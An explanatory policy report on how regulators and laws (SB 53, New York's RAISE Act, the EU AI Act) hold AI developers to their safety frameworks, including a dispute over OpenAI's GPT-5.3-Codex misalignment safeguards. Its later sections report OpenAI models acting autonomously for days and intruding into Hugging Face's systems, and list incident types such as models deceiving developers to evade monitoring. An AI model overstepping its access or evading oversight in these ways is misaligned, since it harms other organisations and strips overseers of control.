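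ASIC's findings also depended on its questions. Very few firms mentioned bias when ASIC asked about the risks of each use, but when it asked about bias directly, more could show that they had considered it. ASIC did not test how any of the 624 uses affected consumers.

### Audits by consent

The ICO took a more cooperative approach between August 2023 and May 2024, when it audited suppliers of AI recruitment software that had agreed to take part. The suppliers' tools found candidates, scored applications and assessed interviews. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and examined evidence such as design documents and system specifications (ICO, *AI tools in recruitment*, 2024).

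The investigations led to 296 recommendations, of which the suppliers accepted 97% in full and 3% in part. The largest group concerned how suppliers managed privacy overall, closely followed by impact assessments and risk management, according to the law firm Doyle Clayton's *Recruiting the right AI* (2024).

The auditors did not compel suppliers to cooperate, but they still found practices that the suppliers' public statements did not reveal. One supplier stated in its privacy information that it kept candidates' profiles for a year, but it restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of them indefinitely. Another had released a tool without a planned accuracy test, relying on the tool being "at least better than random".

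Several suppliers checked their tools for bias by guessing candidates' sex and ethnicity, often from their names. The ICO found that these suppliers generally could not show that their guesses were accurate enough. A supplier could therefore hold complete records of such tests and still not know whether its tool was biased. For the same reason, guessing may not solve the problem of missing data in New York's audits.

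The suppliers accepted 97% of the recommendations, which shows that they were willing to promise changes. The ICO followed up only with some of the suppliers that had significant outstanding problems, and confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards" the recommendations. For the others, acceptance is only their own statement of what they will do. The audits may still have achieved more than a few formal cases would, since several suppliers received detailed advice within ten months and none contested it. The ICO (2024) also published questions for employers to ask before buying such tools, which could help them get evidence from suppliers while they still have some bargaining power.

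### What each regulator could compel

| Inquiry | How the regulator got records | What it could do next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snap | Formal notices demanding documents | Order Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI | No order, after Snap submitted a fifth assessment |
| Rite Aid | Demands for documents, including records that an earlier order required | Sue in federal court | A settlement with a five-year ban |
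| Australian financial firms | Notices to licensed firms | Take enforcement action over any breach | A public report with anonymous case studies |
| UK recruitment suppliers | The suppliers' consent | Make recommendations, with formal powers in reserve | 296 recommendations, none rejected |

Someone searching public documents would have missed most of this evidence. Rite Aid did not tell customers that it used facial recognition and instructed staff not to reveal it to customers or the media, so a search of its website would have suggested there was nothing to audit. The supplier's disclaimer, the lender's committee report and Snap's conflicting statements about teenagers were in private documents.

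Regulators' investigative powers did not guarantee early intervention. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used facial recognition for at least seven years and stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent. The FTC filed its complaint more than three years after the facial recognition alerts it had analysed.

The four inquiries also cannot show how common such failings are, because none of the regulators chose companies at random. The ICO investigated Snap after concerns about its chatbot, and Rite Aid was already under an FTC order. ASIC picked firms it thought were likely to use AI, and warns that they do not represent their industries. The recruitment suppliers may have been unusually well run, since a company with a serious problem had good reason to decline a voluntary audit.

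## Frontier developers' voluntary commitments, scored from public documents

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight safety commitments with the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them and no procedure for checking them. Outsiders had to judge compliance mostly from what the companies chose to publish.

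Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories this way in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The table shows their average scores alongside what an outsider can check. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

| Commitment | What an outsider can check | Average score |
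|---|---|---|
| Red-team models, using both staff and outside experts | Whether the company describes its tests, but not how hard the testers tried | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | Whether the company belongs to a forum, but not what members tell each other | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Very little, because details could help a thief | 17% or 23%, depending on how Palantir counts |
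| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Whether a reward scheme exists and what its rules cover | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | Whether the marks are there, by testing the product | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and safety tests | Whether the reports exist | 64% |
| Research risks to society, and protect privacy and children | Published research and programmes, with no agreed standard for what is enough | 55% |
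| Help to solve major social problems and educate the public | Published programmes | 35% |

The commitment on public reporting is the only one in which the companies promised to publish information. Even the testable promises leave a lot unspecified. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the text does not explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to test.

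At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House list: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The Seoul list also has eight commitments, which Wang and colleagues group under risk management, accountability and transparency. In essence, each company agrees to publish a safety framework that sets out which risks it tests for, when a risk becomes intolerable and what safeguards it will use. Each company also agrees not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below its own thresholds.

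An outsider can check whether a company has published a framework and whether its thresholds are specific. It is much harder to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the company chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides which results to release. The Seoul text also lets companies withhold information that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive detail.

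### From a promise to a score

The White House text does not specify how much red-teaming is enough or what counts as protecting children. Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from a phrase in the text, and wrote a yes-or-no criterion for each. Applying these criteria to the companies produced 480 scores.

The researchers used only documents that the companies had released by the end of 2024, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts, and excluded leaks and press reports. An AI search tool helped them find documents, which they then read themselves. For indicators about a particular model, they scored the company's flagship model.

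Two of the four authors independently scored all 480 items, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 (76%), which Wang and colleagues call substantial, though two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. All four authors then discussed the other 117 until they agreed. They refined their criteria as disagreements came up, so another team starting from the same text might well have produced different scores. Readers can dispute individual scores because the team published its reasons for each one.

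One indicator comes from the commitment on model weights, in which companies committed to "establishing a robust insider threat detection program" to catch staff who might steal or leak them. Companies scored a point if they showed that they ran such a programme for their models or AI services. Anthropic got the point because its safety policy refers to an insider risk programme. Nvidia got zero because it sells related security services to clients but did not clearly say that it uses them itself. OpenAI also got zero, with the note "No evidence found", though the source listed beside its score is an article headlined *OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees*. OpenAI may therefore have been building such a programme, but press reports did not count towards the score.

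Anthropic's point shows only that the company had a written policy. The policy does not reveal how many people work on the programme, what they monitor or whether they have ever caught anyone.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership alone was enough to earn two of the 30 points, but this explains at most 7 percentage points of the gap.

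Companies whose flagship models do not generate audio or images automatically received full marks for marking such content, which partly explains the high average on that commitment. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way, and its score would be 77% without those four indicators. The eight companies that do make such models still averaged 84% on this commitment, their best result on any of the eight commitments.

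The headline average for protecting model weights is 17%, with 11 companies on zero, including Palantir. Elsewhere in the paper, Palantir gets full marks by default because it is not known to develop frontier models, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies on zero. Excluding Palantir gives an average of 18%. The average is low in each case, and no company scored on its commitments got all three points.

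### What a zero means

A company can score zero because it does nothing, keeps its work private, or describes it too vaguely. Anthropic, for example, got zero for one indicator because it described tools for controlling staff access to its systems but did not specifically say that they restrict access to model weights. Wang and colleagues accept that a zero can have any of these causes, and note that companies may have good reasons to keep security measures secret. The researchers may also have missed some documents, since companies often remove them or make them hard to find.

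Secrecy only partly excuses the low scores on security. Each of the three points on model weights went to at least one company, which suggests that companies can disclose useful information without helping thieves. The commitment also suits some signatories better than others. Meta scored zero, but anyone could download the weights of its flagship model, Llama 3.3, so it had little left to protect after the release.

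A zero is more damaging when a company had promised to publish. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but only five got the point for reporting safety evaluations. Several others had published some test results. Cohere, for example, had reported tests for toxic language and bias, but the criterion required tests for severe risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons. Cohere could reasonably dispute its zero, because the White House text says reports should include safety evaluations in areas "such as dangerous capabilities".

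High scores can mislead in the opposite direction, because a company can publish good documents and still behave badly. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met their criteria, even if the company also undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

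OpenAI got all three points for red-teaming, largely because of its system card for o1, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* is more critical of how OpenAI tested an earlier model, GPT-4o. It cites a Washington Post article which reported that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing into a week, and in which a whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. One insider's account may be unfair, but a study of company documents could not have established whether it was.

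Outsiders can also disagree about what a company has disclosed. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for rewarding people who report flaws, citing the company's 2023 announcement of its reward scheme as evidence that the scheme covers problems with models. In July 2024 Transformer, citing the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, reported that it did not. The announcement is older than the article, so a later change to the scheme does not obviously explain the difference.

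The study therefore measures how well companies had documented their commitments in public by the end of 2024. It cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since many companies might have done the same work without them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show success, apply only to companies they suit, and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months.

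### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than disclosure. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, it used public material and a survey of the companies to collect evidence on nine companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

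| Company | Grade in July 2026 | Numerical score (maximum 4.3) | Grade in December 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | No |
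| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. The experts gave the lowest marks, none above a D+, for "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of much more capable AI.

The section on current harms includes some evidence of how models and companies behave, such as the results of safety benchmarks (standard tests that outsiders can run on a model) and the companies' records on serious incidents. A company can probably improve its grade on most of the other indicators just by publishing more documents, but it cannot improve its benchmark results that way. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the four companies that did not answer it came in the bottom four places, perhaps because the experts had less evidence about them or because companies that neglect safety also ignore surveys.

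Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let others download and modify their models. It told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that its customers can build in the safety controls they need and that open models allow independent scrutiny. The objection is fair for controls that Mistral leaves to its customers. But the institute also marked Mistral down for having no full safety framework, which a company can publish whether or not its models are open.

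Axios raises a different concern: the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of its experts share its worries. One indicator is whether companies endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A less worried panel would probably have given higher grades, particularly for existential safety. The panel's views may affect the order of the companies less than they affect the grades, because the same experts judged all nine.

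### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies only on what they disclose. Its 100 indicators cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Those two companies disclose nothing about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

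The fall in the average exaggerates how much companies have retreated. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder to satisfy and added companies that disclose little. The added companies affect only the average, whereas the harder indicators can also explain why existing companies' scores fell. Mistral dropped by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost six points or fewer.

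The team also changed how it gathered information. Every company it scored in 2024 had submitted a report on its own practices, but only seven of the 13 did in 2025, and the team had to compile reports for the others, including Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that write their own reports tend to score much higher, so some of Mistral's fall may reflect a decision not to take part.

But some companies have become more secretive. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model's training in 2024 but not in 2025, though it still ranked among the top three companies.

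A company can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. IBM scored 95 for transparency but 53% in the study of the White House commitments, which covered different questions and an earlier period. The two projects share authors and a method, so their similar criticisms of secrecy do not independently confirm each other.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped voluntary pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. The index's reviewers argued that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

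In February 2026, Anthropic changed its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The commitment had appeared in earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 3.0 changed it. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

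This could be right, since a pause at Anthropic would not stop its competitors. But Anthropic also had competitors when it first made the pledge in 2023. A promise to pause alone matters only when other companies carry on, so withdrawing it because they are carrying on removes it in the situation it was meant for. A defender could reply that a company should withdraw a promise it no longer intends to keep, because regulators and customers might rely on it.

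Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to slow or pause development. The Future of Life Institute points out that these proposals would apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. The proposals also do not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide. Until companies reach such an agreement, outsiders could not detect a company breaking this kind of promise.

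Dropping a pledge to pause shows that a company wants to be free to continue, but the company may still delay a particular model that it considers too dangerous. It does not support the stronger claim by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, that companies now plan to release systems even if they are "demonstrably unsafe".

Companies are also harder to score when they rewrite their promises. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to pause when a model crosses some threshold, but the developer deletes the rule in February and a model crosses the threshold in March. Someone who compares the developer's conduct with its current framework will find no breach, unless a law holds the developer to the earlier version. An assessor needs dated copies of every version to notice the change. Anthropic at least announced its change publicly, so critics could object to it. Its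 overall grade in the safety index stayed at C+ after the change, although the institute urged it to restore the pledge. The institute also praised the framework's commitments to third-party audits.

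## Laws that hold frontier developers to their own safety frameworks

Until 2026, a frontier developer in the United States that broke its own safety framework risked little more than criticism. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect that January, allows the state's attorney general to seek a fine. New York has passed a similar law, and the EU has begun to enforce rules that also depend on documents the developers write.

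### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*).

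A large developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it on its website and comply with it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

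The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models inside the company. The developer can still weaken a commitment, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making any material change.

A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report, which can be a system card, must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

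SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

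- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside any test designed to provoke such behaviour.

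This list is narrow. If a model broke into another company's computers and copied confidential files, but hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the last item describes.

The public will not see the incident reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that does not identify companies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a particular developer has had no incidents, has reported one or has failed to report one.

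SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting a concern contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. Staff without these responsibilities have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

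Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if they fail to publish or send a required document, make a forbidden statement, fail to report an incident or fail to comply with their own frameworks. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

### A standard written by the company

SB 53 requires developers to cover certain topics but does not set a minimum standard for any of them. A company that promises an outside test before every release breaks the law if it skips one. A competitor that promises outside tests "where appropriate" probably complies even if it never decides that one is needed. The vaguer promise is therefore legally safer for the company, but less useful to everyone else.

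Several promises in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are loose. OpenAI commits to having outsiders evaluate a model's capabilities only if it decides that the release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". It may also relax its safeguards without breaching the framework if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise and stays more protective than the competitor. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues analysed the framework's wording in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) and reached the conclusion stated in the title.

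One argument for letting companies write the standard is that tests for dangerous capabilities go out of date quickly. A legislature that had fixed them in 2025 might have required the wrong ones by 2026. A published framework also gives critics something definite to compare with the company's conduct. A month after California's law took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its framework.

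### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity, a level for models that remove existing bottlenecks to carrying out large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI explained in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking evaluations, so the company could not rule out the capability and treated the model as "High" as a precaution.

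The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the High rating triggered a further requirement. A table in OpenAI's framework sets out the risks and safeguards for each capability level. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards include protection "against misalignment", to the framework's High standard, "for large-scale internal deployment".

Misalignment here means that the model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have these safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). If so, OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework, as SB 53 required it to do.

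OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown any. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long enough series of actions to cause a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack. OpenAI relied on the phrase "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" in the table's column on risks. The phrase introduces a description of a model that gets past OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring and so undermines the company's control of all its other risks.

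OpenAI conceded in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and could be read to mean that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. It said it had realised this only recently and would clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

### Testing both readings

The Midas Project's reading fits the safeguards column better. The requirement there has only one condition, "for large-scale internal deployment". A drafter who also wanted to make autonomy a condition could easily have added it.

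Another table in the framework supports the same reading. It lists claims that OpenAI might make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, including that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI should first accept that the requirement applies and then argue, in a written safeguards report, that the model's lack of autonomy satisfies it. On OpenAI's reading, a model that lacks autonomy needs no such report, so the practical difference between the readings may be whether OpenAI had to write one.

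OpenAI's reading fits the column on risks better. The framework requires safeguards that minimise "the associated risk", and the only risk in that row that involves escaping OpenAI's controls depends on autonomy. If a model lacks autonomy, the extra safeguards arguably have no risk to reduce.

The framework's entry for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report if a model has High capabilities in any of the tracked categories, which also include biology. Taken literally, this would apply to every model with a High rating for biology, though the framework's biology entry contains no such requirement. A more natural reading is that the entry covers models that have both long-range autonomy and a High rating. That reading fits OpenAI's account, but it does not remove the separate requirement for cybersecurity.

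The Midas Project seems to have the better reading of the words, though OpenAI has a plausible account of what it meant by them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had expressed some doubt well before anyone had a stake in the answer. It listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, but added "probably".

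Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company still has to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and its evidence was weak. OpenAI acknowledged it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

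The system card contains evidence on both sides. The model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of whether it could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government body that tested the model saw it make progress over tens of hours of analysis.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently in the two assessments. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that capability, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. The two capabilities overlap. One way to qualify as High is to automate cyberattacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets, which OpenAI said it could not rule out. A model that could do this would come close to meeting the framework's definition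 of long-range autonomy, although it might still need some human direction.

OpenAI's defence against the charge of breaking its framework depends heavily on the requirement not applying, because the company did not claim to have equivalent safeguards. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but the system checked activity only after it happened. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

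SB 53's good-faith exception would only partly protect OpenAI. It covers misleading statements, so it could help if the attorney general challenged OpenAI's claim to have complied. The law has no matching exception for a developer that misreads its own framework and so fails to follow it.

### The response to the complaint

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Its announced actions against OpenAI have focused on later events. In September it served a subpoena in an inquiry that includes the July intrusion by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face, another AI company (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November the state sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice,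 *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). No court has ruled on which reading of the framework is correct.

The models in the Hugging Face intrusion reportedly operated on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. His question is fair, since those models appear to meet OpenAI's own condition for safeguards. But their reported autonomy is not evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, had the same ability.

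By then OpenAI had changed which document SB 53 applies to. On 28 May 2026 it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under SB 53.

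OpenAI's new framework copies much of the Preparedness Framework's wording on dangerous capabilities but leaves out the safeguards attached to it. Its middle tier for cyberattacks closely matches the old "High" level, without the disputed requirement on misalignment. Its top tier has the same definition as the old "Critical" level, at which the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the new framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, but it does not promise to stop developing such a model.

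If OpenAI now broke its promise to halt, it could argue that it had broken only a voluntary policy. The attorney general might reply that the new framework describes both documents as setting out OpenAI's practices. SB 53 would still forbid OpenAI from misleading people about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document it was describing. But the law allows a developer to move its strictest promises out of the framework it must obey, and critics may have given developers a reason to do so by holding OpenAI to the wording of its framework.

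### OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had not supported until the governor signed it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion even though it had not triggered the law's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which drew on reporting by Politico.

OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. These would include a model getting past another organisation's security and compromising its confidential information, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to prevent models from getting around a company's internal controls.

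SB 53 already covers some risks from unreleased models, because frameworks and the quarterly summaries must address internal use. The amendments would fill the gap in what developers have to watch for, but would not change who writes the framework. The yearly review that SB 53 requires might not have closed this gap, because the state's technology department has to reconsider only which models and developers the law covers.

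The request came in the final days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if the changes failed. It has a commercial reason to prefer a law to a voluntary promise, because a law would impose the same costs on its competitors. The proposal responds to a real weakness in the definition of an incident, and OpenAI's commercial interest is no reason to reject it.

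### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the law with California's.

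The amended text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds, ten topics and four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law. Developers in both states write their own frameworks, but New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California only requires them to describe how they approach it. Whether this makes frameworks more specific will depend on how strictly New York enforces the requirement.

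The deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours from when the developer decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition prevents a company from delaying its report by putting off a formal decision. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state can sue.

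New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. Large developers must register with it, name their main owners and a contact person, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office must approve any alternative to the three-monthly schedule for reporting on internal risks, whereas in California the developer chooses one itself. The office can also write rules that require further reports or publications if it decides they would help safety and transparency. New York could therefore ask for details of what happened after an incident without a new law.

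MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the amended act leaves out third-party audits and whistleblower protections, which its supporters had first proposed. Without audits, the new office will still depend on what developers write about themselves, unless it uses its rules to ask for more.

### The EU's rules and the Commission's new powers

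The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025.

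A provider can show that it meets its obligations under the EU AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that declines must show compliance in some other way. The code's safety and security chapter requires the provider to write a framework and define its own risk tiers, much as California's law does. However, the code also requires every signatory to consider four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

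This outside list has visibly affected OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, although SB 53 does not mention that risk. OpenAI describes its approach to the risk as exploratory and has no developed set of tiers for it. The company has to address the risk in Europe, but it still decides what counts as adequate.

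The code requires signatories to give several documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models:

- the full safety framework, within five business days of confirming it;
- a model report, normally by the time the model goes on the EU market, with the risk assessment and the reasons for accepting the remaining risks;
- a first report on any serious incident, within two to 15 days depending on the type of harm.

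Signatories must also keep detailed records of the model's design, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and give them to the AI Office if it asks. The public may see only summaries. OpenAI's published document is its complete framework for California but only a summary of its framework for the EU, so European officials should have a fuller version than readers in California do.

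Developers must also keep their model reports up to date. OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. OpenAI judges whether each exception applies, but the AI Office can ask to see its evidence.

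The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a provider to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

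The Commission can impose these fines for withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access, as well as for breaking the underlying safety duties. It can therefore penalise a provider for failing to produce evidence without first proving that a model is dangerous. The Article 29 Working Party proposed much the same principle for data protection in 2010.

### The three laws compared

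| | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
| Who writes the standard | The developer, on ten topics | The provider, within duties set by the act and four risks set by the code | The developer, "in detail", on the same ten topics |
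| Which records must exist | Framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks, incident reports | Full framework, model reports, incident reports, and supporting records for ten years | As in California, plus a registration statement |
| Who may demand them | The state receives the listed documents, and the attorney general can investigate under other powers | The Commission can demand supporting records and test the model | A state office receives the listed documents and can require more by making rules |

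The largest difference concerns the evidence behind the published documents. SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but has no general requirement for them to keep the underlying test data. If a developer blacks out part of a published document, it must keep the full version for five years. That rule preserves only what the developer wrote in the document, which may be very little.

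California's attorney general can still use general investigative powers, as the subpoena to OpenAI shows. Using them takes time and can lead to a dispute over access. In its November lawsuit, the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

The Codex dispute illustrates these differences. To find out whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, California would need to obtain OpenAI's substitute tests and any notes kept by the experts who interpreted them. The Commission could ask for the records kept for ten years under the code and, if they were inadequate, test the model itself. It would then face the same problem as OpenAI, which had no robust test for long-range autonomy when it released the model.

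## The 2026 agent incidents and the records regulators asked for

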